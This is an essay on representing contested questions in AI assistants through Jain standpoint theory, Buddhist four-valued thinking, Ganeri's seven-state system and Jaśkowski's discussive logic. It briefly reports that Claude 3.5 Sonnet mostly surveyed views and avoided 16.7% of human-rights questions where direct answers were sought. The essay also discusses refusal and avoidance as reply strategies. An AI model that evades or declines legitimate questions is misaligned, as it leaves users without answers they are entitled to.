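# Representing contested questions in AI assistants using perspectival and many-valued logics

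## Contested questions and the logical ideas needed to discuss them

A contested question is one on which informed people give incompatible answers, each with reasons. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often receive such questions, and the companies that develop them have to decide what makes a good reply. Philosophers in ancient and medieval India worked on a similar problem. Jain thinkers qualified an assertion with the standpoint from which it holds, and Buddhist texts allowed that a claim might be true, false, both or neither. Modern logicians have built formal systems around both ideas. In perspectival logics, each claim is tied to a standpoint, while many-valued logics have truth values besides true and false.

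Suppose a user asks an assistant whether eating meat is wrong. The assistant can argue for a yes or no answer, decline to answer, survey the views people hold, or answer from a named view. For example, it could explain what a utilitarian, who judges acts by the suffering and happiness they cause, would conclude about factory farming.

Each option has a drawback. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) divides declining to answer political questions into outright refusal and avoidance, where the assistant offers related information that doesn't answer the question. An assistant asked what share of the budget should go to schools might avoid the question by mentioning the pupils' ages. Avoidance can still favor one side, since a user may take a bare statement of the current share as approval of it. A survey of views tells the user far more, but somebody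 has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and presenting a weak view next to a strong one can make them look equal.

Surveying views and answering from a chosen one are also aims of pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) argues for this effort, objecting that developers were optimising their systems for averaged human preferences even though the variation between people is informative.

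An assistant also has to notice whether a question is contested at all. In early 2025, Fisher and colleagues put 48 questions drawn from the UN's declaration of human rights to several models, wanting direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, responded to 68.8% of the questions by surveying different views and avoided answering another 16.7%.

### Four sources of dispute

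People disagree for different reasons, and what would help depends on the reason.

Sometimes the evidence conflicts. At a trial, one witness might say the defendant was at a warehouse while another says she was across town. Each account is consistent on its own, but they cannot both be right. In physics, relativity and quantum mechanics contradict each other, though strong evidence supports both.

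Some questions are contested because the evidence is missing. Biologists can use what they know of life on Earth to argue either way about whether anything lives in the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, but nobody has sampled the water.

People sometimes weigh values differently. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) describes a robot that must decide whether to sedate a person in acute distress. Someone who looks only at consequences leans towards sedating at once to limit the harm, while someone who starts from duties hesitates to override the person's autonomy, even if the two agree on every medical fact.

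Sometimes people disagree because they mean different things by a word. Astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet agree about its mass and orbit. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski, who published an early logic for contradictory claims in 1948, began from cases like this one. If a term is vague, a speaker can truly say that it applies to an object in one sense and doesn't apply in another.

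Real questions mix these kinds of disagreement. The question about meat involves values, but also evidence about what fish feel, and perhaps two senses of "wrong". Telling the kinds apart matters because they are resolved in different ways. A definition can settle the dispute about Pluto, and a probe could settle the one about Europa, but no amount of data would settle how much autonomy is worth.

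### Truth values and explosion

A truth value is the status a logic gives a sentence. Classical logic, the standard system since the late nineteenth century, has two truth values, true and false. Negation swaps them, so "not-A" is true exactly when A is false. A conjunction, "A and B", is true when both parts are true and false otherwise. It follows that "A or not-A" is always true (the law of excluded middle) and "A and not-A" is never true (the law of non-contradiction).

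Neither truth value fits the jury's information about the warehouse or a biologist's about Europa. A probability doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since a cautious observer might say 50% in both, for the jury because strong evidence points each way and for the biologist because there is hardly any. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) points out that the four-valued logic of Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn uses the value "both" for too much evidence and "neither" for too little.

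Classical logic has a worse difficulty with the trial. Let A be "the defendant was at the warehouse", and let B be any sentence at all, say "the judge owns the warehouse". If the jury accepts both witnesses, classical logic takes it from their testimony to B. Ganeri (2002), in *Jaina Logic and the Philosophical Basis of Pluralism*, sets out the proof in six lines:

1. A; not-A. (Two separate premises, one from each witness.)
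2. A and not-A. (From line 1 by *adjunction*, the rule that from two sentences one may infer their conjunction.)
3. "A and not-A" holds if and only if "B and not-B" holds. (Classically every contradiction is false whatever the facts, so any two contradictions are equivalent.)
4. If B and not-B, then B. (A conjunction implies its parts.)
5. If A and not-A, then B. (From lines 3 and 4.)
6. B. (From lines 2 and 5.)

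The proof works whatever B is about, so in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. This principle is called explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed it, and it became orthodox only when logic took mathematical form.

A logic is paraconsistent if explosion fails in it. To build one, a logician has to reject at least one step in the proof of explosion, and each choice has its own drawback.

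Jaśkowski blocked line 2 of the proof. He treated the premises as contributions to a discussion, so that a sentence counts as asserted when some participant asserts it. If one witness asserts A, another asserts not-A, and nobody asserts the conjunction, the proof cannot continue. But this also blocks harmless conjunctions. If one witness saw a white van and another read a number plate ending in 7, the jury may not conclude, by this logic alone, that the van was white and its plate ended in 7.

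The other approach keeps adjunction and gives A a further truth value, "both true and false", which PhilPapers' *paraconsistent logic* describes as one standard option. Line 3 then fails, because two contradictions no longer need to have the same value. But this approach gives up the method of elimination, which infers B from "A or B" and "not-A". Suppose A is both true and false, and B is only false. "A or B" is true because A is true, and "not-A" is true because A is also false. The inference therefore has true premises and a false conclusion. This is a real loss, because detectives and people looking for lost keys rely on this method to eliminate possibilities.

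Using a paraconsistent logic doesn't require believing that contradictions are true. That belief, called dialetheism, is a separate and much stronger claim, and the Stanford entry notes that many paraconsistent logics keep the law of non-contradiction as a theorem. The reason for using such a logic can be an everyday one. The introduction to *Paraconsistency* observes that telling people with contradictory beliefs that they are committed to believing everything would make no progress in most debates.

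The risk that a contradiction will let a program derive any claim at all is practical when the program draws formal inferences from stored claims, which is the case Belnap had in mind. *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (2026) credits him mainly with the idea of using the existing four-valued system in a computer that answers questions from a database with contradictions and gaps. A language model does not work by running formal proofs, and it can absorb many contradictory web pages without concluding an unrelated claim, such as that the judge owns the warehouse. For ordinary conversation, the more modest lesson is that someone can take both A and not-A seriously at once and still reason sensibly.

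### Doctrinalism, scepticism and pluralism

Ganeri asks what a rational person should do in that position. He starts from classical Indian philosophy, where rival schools had good arguments on both sides of questions such as whether souls are eternal. The schools contradicted one another, but each school's own claims were consistent. Ganeri calls each internally consistent body of claims a standpoint (in Sanskrit, *naya*), and a proposition is "arguable" if someone can assert it from at least one standpoint. He distinguishes three responses to a set of propositions that are all arguable but cannot all be true. He does not discuss AI assistants, but these responses apply to them fairly well.

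Doctrinalism holds that one can always, in principle, discover which of two inconsistent propositions is true, and that one should then reject the other. An assistant that gives one answer behaves this way. Ganeri grants that this is the ideal but adds that philosophers rarely reach it. In setting up his problem, he also stipulates that an impartial observer *cannot* tell which standpoint is correct. A doctrinalist can then pick a side only for historical, cultural or sociological reasons. In an assistant, those reasons would be whatever leanings it got from its training data and its makers.

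Doctrinalism looks much better without the stipulation. Fisher and colleagues mention "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a question that strains their scheme for choosing between kinds of reply. People dispute it, but the evidence overwhelmingly supports yes, so an assistant that presented the two sides as equally supported would commit the error known as false balance. Ganeri's other two responses are for questions that the evidence and arguments leave open, and his logic does not identify which questions those are.

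The sceptic holds that equally good reasons to assert and to reject a proposition cancel out, so nobody is justified in doing either. Ganeri attributes this view to the Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna and to the Greek followers of Pyrrho. The obvious counterpart is an assistant that declines to answer, but the match is loose, because an assistant that says "I don't discuss politics" is stating a policy and making no claim about the arguments. A sceptical assistant would have to say that the cases for and against eating meat are equally good and that no one is entitled to a verdict, which plenty of philosophers on both sides would dispute. Scepticism also strains the law of excluded middle, since the sceptic wants to reject A without having to accept not-A.

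The pluralist accepts both propositions conditionally, holding that A is justified from one standpoint and not-A from another. This was the Jain response. An assistant that answers from a named view does the same, one standpoint at a time. A survey of views does too, if it includes the assumptions behind each answer. "Some people think eating meat is wrong and others disagree" is true, but it omits what one would have to accept to reach each conclusion, which is the part that matters to a pluralist.

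Ganeri compares the Jain logician to a court recorder, who lays out all the testimony as clearly as possible, in a form that people can still reason from, without saying which witness is lying. If every witness agrees on one point and only some on another, the record should show the difference. Because adjunction fails, the pluralist may conjoin two claims from the same standpoint but not from different ones, and so never has to assert "A and not-A" from any standpoint.

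Systems designed to be pluralist often end up doctrinalist. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* finds that many of them apply one moral perspective per decision, chosen by a ranking or some higher-level rule. The paper's own robot instead compromises by giving the least sedation that will relieve the distress, guiding the person gently and offering reassurance. It can do this because doses can vary in size. An assistant that answers questions has less room to compromise than a robot choosing what to do, because no sentence lies halfway between "the defendant was at the warehouse" and "she was not".

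### The Jain and Buddhist sources, and their use in AI

Jainism is an Indian religion of strict non-violence whose surviving teaching goes back to Mahāvīra, an ascetic of about the sixth century BCE. Its philosophers defended non-one-sidedness (*anekāntavāda*), the doctrine that things have many aspects and that an unqualified assertion captures only some of them. They also developed seven forms of qualified assertion to go with it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the doctrine to Mahāvīra's ethics of respect for living things, which became respect for other people's views in philosophy.

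Buddhism began in the same region at about the same time, with Siddhārtha Gautama, the Buddha. Priest, a philosopher who has connected Buddhist thought with modern logic, reports that thinkers of the period commonly assumed four possibilities for any claim: true, false, both and neither. Mahāvīra and the Buddha handled hard questions differently. In a passage translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jaina Philosophy* (2023), Mahāvīra says that the soul is eternal, since it never ceases to exist, and also non-eternal, since it is reborn at different times as an animal, a human or a god. The Buddha was known for refusing to answer such questions.

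Scholars dispute whether either scheme amounts to a logic. *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science* (2025) states that the four Buddhist alternatives correspond precisely to Belnap's four values. *A One-Valued Logic for Non-One-Sidedness* (2013) argues that the seven Jain forms are an exhaustive list of possible statements and not a logic in the modern sense, because they come with no rules for what follows from what. If that is right, it makes no sense to ask whether explosion holds among them until someone supplies those rules.

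Very little published work applies either tradition's logic to AI assistants. The closest example, from the Western tradition, is Allen's (2025) *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, which connects a paraconsistent reasoner to a language model. The model gives separate outputs for whether it could verify a claim and whether it could refute it. Chhem and Cheab's (2025) book on Buddhist thought and AI has two chapters on the four Buddhist options and AI reasoning. *Pramana* (2026) trains language models to follow the reasoning steps of Nyāya, a rival Indian school that was neither Jain nor Buddhist.

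*Context and Complementarity* (2025) applies a logic inspired by the Jain scheme to quantum physics. *Fuzzy Modeling and Natural Language Processing for Panini's Sanskrit Grammar* (2010) converts the scheme's seven forms into degrees of truth to remove their uncertainty, which is close to the opposite of what the Jains wanted. JainGPT grew out of a search engine for scanned Jain books, according to Religion Unplugged's *'Another Step In The Evolution'*. It helps people find what Jain texts contain, but does not apply Jain logic to their questions.

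## How Jain philosophers qualify an assertion

Jain philosophers built two further theories on non-one-sidedness. In *nayavāda*, the theory of standpoints, they classified the ways a person grasps some aspects of a thing and misses others. In *syādvāda*, the theory of qualified speech, they explained how a speaker should use the word *syāt* to mark an assertion as restricted.

### Many aspects and seven standpoints

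Around the start of the common era, Indian schools argued over questions such as whether a pot exists before the potter makes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jains held that the pot already exists in respect of its substance, the clay, but not in respect of its modes, such as its shape and function. They thought that everything that exists arises, decays and persists all at once. On their view, a thing allows many true descriptions because it has many aspects, not because people have different opinions about it.

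The question mattered more for the self than for pots, as Mundra explains in *non-one-sidedness*. If the self were absolutely eternal, it could never change, so nobody could progress towards liberation. If it were absolutely transient, nobody would last long enough to reach it. The self must therefore be permanent in one respect and impermanent in another, which was Mahāvīra's answer about the soul. He sometimes put *siyā* ("in some way"; *syāt* in Sanskrit) before each half of such an answer.

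Nobody can attend to every aspect of a thing at once, and Jain authors sorted the ways of attending into seven standpoints. They matched these standpoints with rival schools, and they thought each school had noticed something real but denied the other aspects.

| Standpoint | What a person attends to | Who went wrong by stopping there, according to the Jains |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive (*naigama*) | Unity and difference, but not both at the same time | Nyāya-Vaiśeṣika philosophers, who made substances and their properties separate things |
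| Synthesising (*saṃgraha*) | What things have in common | Advaita Vedānta and Sāṃkhya, for whom only the permanent and all-inclusive is real |
| Empirical (*vyavahāra*) | The differences people deal with in everyday life | Cārvāka materialists, who left out souls |
| Actual (*ṛjusūtra*) | What is before the senses at this moment | Buddhists, for whom only the momentary is real |
| Semantic (*śabda*) | Grammatical differences between words | Grammarians, who took language to be the basic reality |
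| Etymological (*samabhirūḍha*) | Differences in the origins of words | Grammarians |
| Actual etymological (*evaṃbhūta*) | Whether a word's origin fits the thing right now, as if one called a woman a baker only while she was baking | Grammarians |

In this scheme a standpoint is a kind of attention, whereas Ganeri uses the word for the body of claims that a school builds from it. The difference affects how one judges a school. The Jains thought it legitimate to attend to the momentary, but an error to deny, as the Buddhists did, that anything lasts. Balcerowicz (2003), in *Some Remarks on the Naya Method*, translates a verse by Siddhasena Divākara, a Jain author of the late fifth century. Siddhasena wrote that standpoints are false views when each is strictly confined to its own sphere, but lead to truth when people understand them as depending on one another. Pūjyapāda, in the sixth century,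 compared them to threads, which cannot serve as cloth until somebody weaves them.

### *Syāt*, *eva* and the seven forms

In the standard Jain formulas, *syāt* limits a claim, and *eva* ("certainly" or "only") shows that the speaker has no doubt within that limit. *Syāt* therefore does not mean "maybe" here, though in ordinary Sanskrit it means "it may be". A comparable English sentence is "At sea level, water certainly boils at 100 °C", where "at sea level" limits the claim. *Illuminator of Jaina Tenets*, a Jain handbook, also takes *eva* to mark what is necessarily the case in a particular context.

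Balcerowicz cites a medieval commentary by Malliṣeṇa that compares three sentences. "It is nothing but existent" (*sad eva*), which uses *eva* without *syāt*, is defective because it excludes every other aspect. "It is existent" (*sat*) is acceptable as a statement of one standpoint because it leaves the other aspects open. "It is, in a certain sense, existent" (*syāt sat*) makes the restriction explicit. By this standard, an assistant could give a utilitarian's verdict on eating meat without any preface, as long as it did not present that verdict as all there is to say.

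Jain authors combined the two words with three predicates: "is", "is not" and "inexpressible" (*avaktavya*). These combinations developed over centuries. In *Dharmakīrti's criticism of the Jaina doctrine of multiplexity of reality (anekāntavāda)*, Balcerowicz finds the three predicates in the later parts of the Jain canon and a developed sevenfold scheme by about the end of the fifth century. The monk Vādidevasūri (1086–1169) gave the seven forms as follows:

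| Sanskrit | English |
|---|---|
| *syād asty eva* | In a certain respect, it certainly is. |
| *syān nāsty eva* | In a certain respect, it certainly is not. |
| *syād asty eva, syān nāsty eva* | In a certain respect, it certainly is; in a certain respect, it certainly is not. |
| *syād avaktavyam eva* | In a certain respect, it is certainly inexpressible. |
| *syād asty eva, syād avaktavyam eva* | In a certain respect, it certainly is; in a certain respect, it is certainly inexpressible. |
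| *syān nāsty eva, syād avaktavyam eva* | In a certain respect, it certainly is not; in a certain respect, it is certainly inexpressible. |
| *syād asty eva, syān nāsty eva, syād avaktavyam eva* | In a certain respect, it certainly is; in a certain respect, it certainly is not; in a certain respect, it is certainly inexpressible. |

A speaker calls a pot "inexpressible" when she wants to convey its being and its not-being at the same time. One Jain commentator explained that no single word can do this, though scholars still disagree about what "inexpressible" means.

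The list stops at seven because a speaker can use or leave out each of the three predicates, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the one that leaves out all three asserts nothing. Śāntisūri, another Jain commentator, said that "is", "is not" and "inexpressible" are complete accounts of a thing and that the four mixtures of them are incomplete. He concluded that no further form was possible.

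### The pot and classical logic

*Syāt* indicates that a claim holds in some respect, without specifying which. To specify the respect, Jain authors used four parameters: substance, place, time and condition. (Siddhasena had listed eight, but four became standard.) Balcerowicz illustrates them with a stock example, a pot, which he takes from a seventeenth-century manual. With respect to substance, the pot exists as something made of clay and not as something made of water. With respect to place, it exists in the city of Pāṭaliputra and not in Kānyakubja. With respect to time, it exists in the autumn and not in the spring, and with respect to condition, it exists as something black and not as something red.

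"The pot exists" and "the pot does not exist" look like A and not-A. Balcerowicz argues that both sentences are incomplete, and he completes them by attaching an index to each predicate. Let A mean "exists with respect to substance", with the index S1 for clay and S2 for water. Of a pot x, the Jain asserts:

A<sub>S1</sub>x and not-A<sub>S2</sub>x

A contradiction would need the same index twice, as in "A<sub>S1</sub>x and not-A<sub>S1</sub>x", which the Jain does not assert. Place, time and condition work the same way. The proof of explosion does not apply, because it needs a sentence and its negation as premises, and the Jain's two sentences are compatible. The law of excluded middle also holds, since the pot either exists in Pāṭaliputra or does not. On this reading, classical logic is enough for reasoning about the pot, and the critics who accused the Jains of abandoning the law of non-contradiction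 had overlooked the indices. The *Illuminator* supports Balcerowicz, since it defines the sevenfold scheme as affirming and denying something of one subject "without incurring logical contradiction".

The role of the index is less clear. Balcerowicz writes that a change of context makes the same words homonymic, which would make "exists" a little like "bank", a word with two meanings. Mundra denies that the Jains were equivocating. On his account, "existent" and "nonexistent" remain contraries, and the parameters only specify where each applies. Mundra's account seems to fit the pot example better, because a pot can be in one city and absent from another without "exist" having two meanings.

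The pot is an easy case because people in Pāṭaliputra and Kānyakubja don't disagree about whether it exists. For the question about eating meat, the index would have to be something like a moral theory, and the people who disagree might well reply that they are judging it in the same respect.

Several modern logicians, including Ganeri and Priest, have built many-valued or paraconsistent systems from the Jain sevenfold scheme. Balcerowicz objected in 2008 that this approach "may read modern concepts into an ancient theory" that could not accommodate them. He allowed that the systems might be interesting in their own right, but he thought that Ganeri had to some extent stopped interpreting the Jains and that the logician Fabien Schang had stopped entirely.

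In *A One-Valued Logic for Non-One-Sidedness*, Schang quotes these complaints and concedes that nothing in the texts suggests more than two truth values, although he had earlier proposed a system with seven and then one with fifteen. He still defends formalising because it draws distinctions that informal discussion blurs, such as the one he makes between three grades of inconsistency. In the light grade, someone asserts a sentence from one standpoint and denies it from another. In the mild grade, she asserts and denies it from the same standpoint. In the strong grade, she answers both yes and no to the same question. Schang finds only the light grade in the Jain scheme and calls it harmless to Aristotle's law of non-contradiction, so his formal analysis brings him close to Balcerowicz's conclusion.

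Schang's replacement system is harder to defend. In it, a sentence's value is a pair of answers, to whether one can assert the sentence and whether one can deny it. The Jain answers yes to both, from different standpoints, and this pair is the system's only value. Because every sentence receives the same value, the system could not help an assistant distinguish a contested question from a settled one. Schang also treats "inexpressible" as silence about subjects beyond human categories, such as the ultimate self, but Jain authors applied the word to ordinary objects such as pots.

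### Dharmakīrti's camel

Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the sixth century, thought the Jain doctrine of non-one-sidedness was nonsense. He wrote that the Jains claim a camel is yoghurt in a certain sense and in a certain sense is not. He asked why, in that case, a person told to eat yoghurt does not run towards a camel.

Dharmakīrti uses the joke to argue that if everything shares the nature of everything else, nothing distinguishes the camel from the yoghurt. If the Jain answers that people eat yoghurt and leave the camel alone because yoghurt has some special quality, then that quality is what yoghurt really is. The camel lacks it, so it is no longer true that each thing has both natures. Dharmakīrti adds that someone who recognised no real distinction between the two could not form separate ideas of them, and so could not state the theory that mixes them.

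The Jain philosophers who answered Dharmakīrti mostly said that they had never held such a view, and Balcerowicz's search of the earlier literature supports them. Jain authors before him illustrated the sevenfold scheme almost entirely with pots and cloth. Balcerowicz finds no example that uses camels, and no text that treats two unrelated things as identical. The Jains ascribed a property to one thing in a certain respect. Dharmakīrti also leaves out the four parameters that specify the respect. With these restored, the claim becomes something like "camels and yoghurt are both real things, but of different kinds", which does not imply that a person could eat a camel in place of yoghurt.

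Akalaṅka replied in the eighth century that, by the Buddhists' own account, the Buddha had once been born as a deer. People venerate the Buddha but eat deer, so things that are identical in one respect do not necessarily deserve the same treatment. Haribhadra argued similarly that a description can fit both poison and medicine, but people who want medicine do not take poison. Abhayadeva, in the eleventh century, did not even accept that "being a real thing" is a single universal present in both the camel and the yoghurt.

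These answers refute the camel objection, but once the respects are specified, Jain claims can look too obvious to be worth defending. No Buddhist would deny that the pot is in one city and not in another. The best reply is that the claims about permanence and change were not obvious to everyone, since some schools held that only the permanent is real and others that only the momentary is real.

Balcerowicz doubts that Dharmakīrti was ignorant of the Jain position and thinks he caricatured it deliberately. Dharmakīrti called the Jains "shameless". Haribhadra replaced the insult with a neutral phrase when he quoted the passage, while Akalaṅka called Dharmakīrti a jester. Balcerowicz remarks that neither side was living up to its own principles of non-violence and compassion.

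### Tolerance and superiority

Many modern readers nevertheless see non-one-sidedness as non-violence towards other people's ideas. Mundra traces the phrase "intellectual *ahiṃsā*" (non-violence) to the scholar A. B. Dhruva, whose work on the subject appeared in 1933. The Pluralism Project's *Anekantavada* reports that many Jains in the West think the doctrine nurtures religious tolerance. It quotes an American Jain who considers it a duty to listen to a Muslim's beliefs and learn from them.

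Classical authors used it for other purposes, some of them practical. In the History of Philosophy interview *Marie-Hélène Gorisse on Jain Epistemology*, Gorisse mentions Saṅghadāsa, a sixth-century commentator who adapted overly strict monastic rules by interpreting them in context. Most uses were metaphysical. Balcerowicz notes that Jain authors placed rival philosophies only among the standpoints, and kept the sevenfold scheme for problems such as how a whole relates to its parts, or how a thing can both last and change. Sorting opinions about eating meat into "is", "is not" and "inexpressible" is therefore a new use of the scheme.

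The Jains were also quite sure of their own position. They believed that Mahāvīra and the other great teachers, the Jinas, were omniscient, and Balcerowicz explains that this belief ultimately guaranteed for them that truth exists and that people can know it. They accepted only Jain scriptures and their commentaries as authoritative. Jain authors liked the Indian story of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and mistake it for the whole animal. The story requires somebody who can see the whole elephant. The Jains thought their teachers could, but an AI company that arranges standpoints for its users has nobody who can.

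This certainty affected how Jains treated their rivals. In the interview, Gorisse says they attacked other theories as incoherent, not merely one-sided. When the interviewer asks whether non-one-sidedness should apply to itself, she suggests it works at a higher level, much as the rules for objects moving in space do not apply to space itself. That may answer the logical puzzle, but it also exempts the Jain position from the treatment every other position receives.

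Cort (*"Intellectual Ahiṃsā" Revisited*, 2000) argues that Jains used the doctrine of manifoldness (*anekāntavāda*) to show that other schools' metaphysics had only relative truth, while claiming absolute truth for their own on the basis of the Jina's omniscience. Dundas (*Beyond Anekantavada*, 2002) similarly describes the doctrine as a technique that could promote the Jain analysis of the world over its competitors. Soni (*Manifoldness, Jaina theory of*, 1998) accepts that the doctrine can be seen as intellectual non-violence, but adds that Jains defended it as vehemently as others defended their own views.

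Jain writers also distinguished fairness from a refusal to judge. Dundas discusses the *Gurutattvapradīpa*, a medieval polemic about the ideal of "standing in the middle" (*madhyastha*). It criticises people who go along with every idea because they cannot tell good positions from bad ones, and it notes that a professional judge of jewels does not stay neutral between glass and a precious stone. Presenting climate change denial as equally credible as climate science is the same mistake.

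Even Yaśovijaya, a seventeenth-century monk and one of the more generous Jain thinkers, counted indiscriminate attachment to all views as a kind of false belief. He thought principled non-Jains had real virtues because they were loyal to their own scriptures, and he accepted that followers of other paths could avoid one-sidedness. His opponent Dharmasāgara denied that outsiders had any such merit. But Dundas finds that Yaśovijaya always considered Jainism superior to other paths.

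The historical evidence favours Cort and Dundas, though it does not show that Jain respect for rivals was a pretence. Haribhadra wrote against Buddhist doctrines and still called the Buddha a great sage. Chapple, in *Lessons of Ahimsa and Anekanta for Contemporary Life*, contrasts this with legends in which Haribhadra has hundreds of Buddhists boiled in oil to avenge his nephews. The legends first appear about four centuries after his death, so they are better evidence of what later Jains were willing to repeat than of what he did. To place a rival among the standpoints, a Jain had to learn what the rival believed and say what was right about it. Haribhadra did this well enough that his 87-verse summary of the Indian schools is still used as a textbook.

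## Two formal versions of the sevenfold scheme

Jain authors listed seven forms of assertion without giving rules for what follows from what. Two modern philosophers have supplied them. Ganeri's system records which claims belong to the same standpoint. Priest's system, in *Plurivalent Logics* (2014), lets a sentence have several truth values at once but does not record where each value came from. Balcerowicz objects that systems like these read modern concepts into an old theory, but a system can be useful to an assistant even if it is historically inaccurate.

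### Ganeri's seven states

Ganeri starts from a set S of standpoints, each of them internally consistent. A standpoint "asserts" a proposition if the proposition is among its claims. A proposition p can then have three basic values:

- p is *t* if at least one standpoint in S asserts p.
- p is *f* if at least one standpoint in S asserts not-p.
- p is *u* if at least one standpoint in S asserts neither p nor not-p.

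The letters abbreviate "true", "false" and "non-assertible", Ganeri's translation of *avaktavya* ("inexpressible"). The names are stronger than the definitions, since a proposition counts as "true" here as soon as one standpoint asserts it. *Syāt* becomes "some standpoint asserts that". Gokhale gives the word almost the same meaning in *Jaina Theory of Multiple Facets of Reality and Truth*, rendering "*syāt*, the self is permanent" as "there is a standpoint that makes 'the self is permanent' true". "Asserts" is the safer verb for a contested question, because two standpoints can assert incompatible propositions without both being true.

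A proposition can have more than one of these values. Each standpoint asserts p, asserts not-p or is neutral, and it cannot do two of these at once because it is consistent. If S has any members, at least one of the three attitudes must occur in it. That leaves seven possible combinations, by the same count that limits the Jain forms to seven. These are the seven non-empty subsets of {t, f, u}, and each one describes exactly one state of the whole discussion:

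| State of the discussion | Values of p | Jain form |
|---|---|---|
| Every standpoint asserts p | t | It is |
| Every standpoint asserts not-p | f | It is not |
| Some assert p and all the others assert not-p | t, f | It is; it is not |
| Every standpoint is neutral | u | It is inexpressible |
| Some assert p and all the others are neutral | t, u | It is; it is inexpressible |
| Some assert not-p and all the others are neutral | f, u | It is not; it is inexpressible |
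| Some assert p, some assert not-p and the others are neutral | t, f, u | It is; it is not; it is inexpressible |

A proposition can be in only one of the seven states, but it can have more than one value at once. Four of the states include the value t, so identifying a state requires specifying which values are absent as well as which are present.

Suppose S contains three standpoints on farming animals. Utilitarianism includes the claims that farming causes animals great suffering for a small benefit and that this is wrong. Strict contractarianism holds that moral duties exist only between beings who can make agreements with one another, and therefore that nobody owes animals anything. Animal science consists of findings about animals' bodies and behaviour and makes no moral claims.

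| Claim | Utilitarianism | Contractarianism | Animal science | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating farmed animals is wrong | asserts | denies | neutral | t, f, u |
| Farmed animals can suffer | asserts | asserts | asserts | t |

(To deny a claim is to assert its negation.) The moral claim counts as disputed, and the claim about suffering counts as agreed. An assistant with this record could tell a user that the disagreement is about what people owe to animals. That would be new to a user who had assumed that anyone who defends eating meat must think animals feel nothing.

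The result depends heavily on which standpoints S contains. Adding one on which animals are machines without feelings would make the claim about suffering disputed too, and it would be just as disputed if it were asserted from ninety-nine standpoints and denied from only one. The value u is even easier to produce. Ganeri's example of neutrality is physics, which gives no reason to think that happiness is a virtue or that it isn't. Physics is equally neutral about whether hens suffer, so adding it to S would change the values of that claim from t to t and u, although nobody has raised a doubt. The value u is informative only if S leaves out standpoints irrelevant to the question, and the definitions include no rule for identifying them.

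### Is "inexpressible" silence or contradiction?

Vādidevasūri explained the fourth form as a simultaneous assertion and denial, which sounds like a contradiction. Ganeri discusses two earlier interpretations that treat it as one. Bharucha and Kamat count p as inexpressible if some standpoint asserts "p and not-p". Matilal counts it as inexpressible if some standpoint asserts p and also asserts not-p, though perhaps not their conjunction.

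Ganeri answers that this reading would make four of the seven forms mean the same thing. A standpoint that asserts both p and not-p already makes p both true and false, so adding "it is", "it is not" or both to "it is inexpressible" would change nothing. He also thinks the Jains had no motive for such a reading. Indian philosophers commonly attacked rival theories by showing that they contradicted themselves, and the Jains strenuously denied that charge against their own.

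Ganeri cites as support Prabhācandra, a medieval Jain logician who asked why there are exactly seven values. Prabhācandra wrote that in the fourth value "there is no grasp of truth or falsity", and he explicitly rejected a simultaneous combination of the two. This is good evidence against the contradictory reading but weaker evidence for Ganeri's own, because Prabhācandra also says that one cannot tell which of the two values the claim has. That could describe a standpoint that tries to settle a question and fails, as well as one that never considers it.

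Clerbout and Gorisse, in slides collected in *A Day of Indian Logic* (Uckelman 2009), also treat the fourth value as a gap. They give the example of a failed presupposition, where one can neither assert nor deny that "this" is a pot because there is no particular pot to talk about. They doubt that the contradictory reading would make the values collapse, but they agree with Ganeri, against Priest, that the Jains wanted to avoid a paraconsistent result.

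A gap of Ganeri's kind doesn't require any change to classical logic. Animal science is neutral about whether eating farmed animals is wrong. It includes the trivial claim that eating them either is wrong or isn't, but it doesn't include either of those two claims on its own. In Ganeri's system, a proposition has two possible truth values, three possible statuses within one standpoint, and seven in the whole discussion. The Jain can accept that "p and not-p" is never true but reject the further principle that p and not-p can never both be assertible.

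### Jaśkowski's discussive logic

This combination resembles Jaśkowski's logic for contradictory claims. Omori (2022) considers Jaśkowski's most important contribution to be the distinction between contradictory and trivial theories. A theory is contradictory if it contains some sentence and its negation, and trivial, or "overfilled", if it contains every sentence. In classical logic, explosion makes every contradictory theory trivial. Jaśkowski wanted a logic in which a theory could be contradictory without being trivial. One of his motives was that scientists sometimes explain different groups of phenomena with conflicting hypotheses.

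Jaśkowski built his logic, D2, from modal logic, the logic of "possibly" and "necessarily". Modal logicians usually call a sentence possible if it is true in at least one possible world. Jaśkowski replaced the worlds with the participants in a discussion, so that "possibly A" becomes "someone asserts A". A sentence A is a theorem of D2 if "possibly A" is a theorem of S5, a modal logic in which every world counts as possible from every other. *Variations on Jaśkowski's discursive logic* (Dunin-Kęplicz, Powała and Szałas, 2018) describes the idea behind D2 as the fusion of knowledge from several participants.

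Adjunction fails in D2 for the same reason that it fails for possibility. A die can land on two and it can land on five, but a single throw cannot land on both. Likewise, utilitarianism includes the claim that eating farmed animals is wrong and contractarianism includes the claim that it isn't, but neither includes the conjunction. Adjunction still holds within one standpoint. Utilitarianism includes the claims that farmed animals can suffer and that eating them is wrong, so it also includes their conjunction.

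The restriction also blocks arguments that people would want to make. Suppose a utilitarian standpoint includes "if fish feel pain, catching them for sport is wrong" but is neutral about whether fish feel pain, while animal science includes "fish feel pain" and no moral claims. Each standpoint includes one premise, but neither includes the conclusion that catching fish for sport is wrong. Moral arguments very often combine a factual premise from one source with a principle from another, so an assistant that followed this logic strictly would miss many of them.

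Jaśkowski's remedy was a new conditional, in which "if A then B" means "if anyone in the discussion asserts A, then B". The conclusion about fish then follows, because someone does assert that fish feel pain. But the utilitarian's premise now means "if anyone asserts that fish feel pain, catching them for sport is wrong". No utilitarian believes that, because one participant's assertion isn't enough to make fishing wrong.

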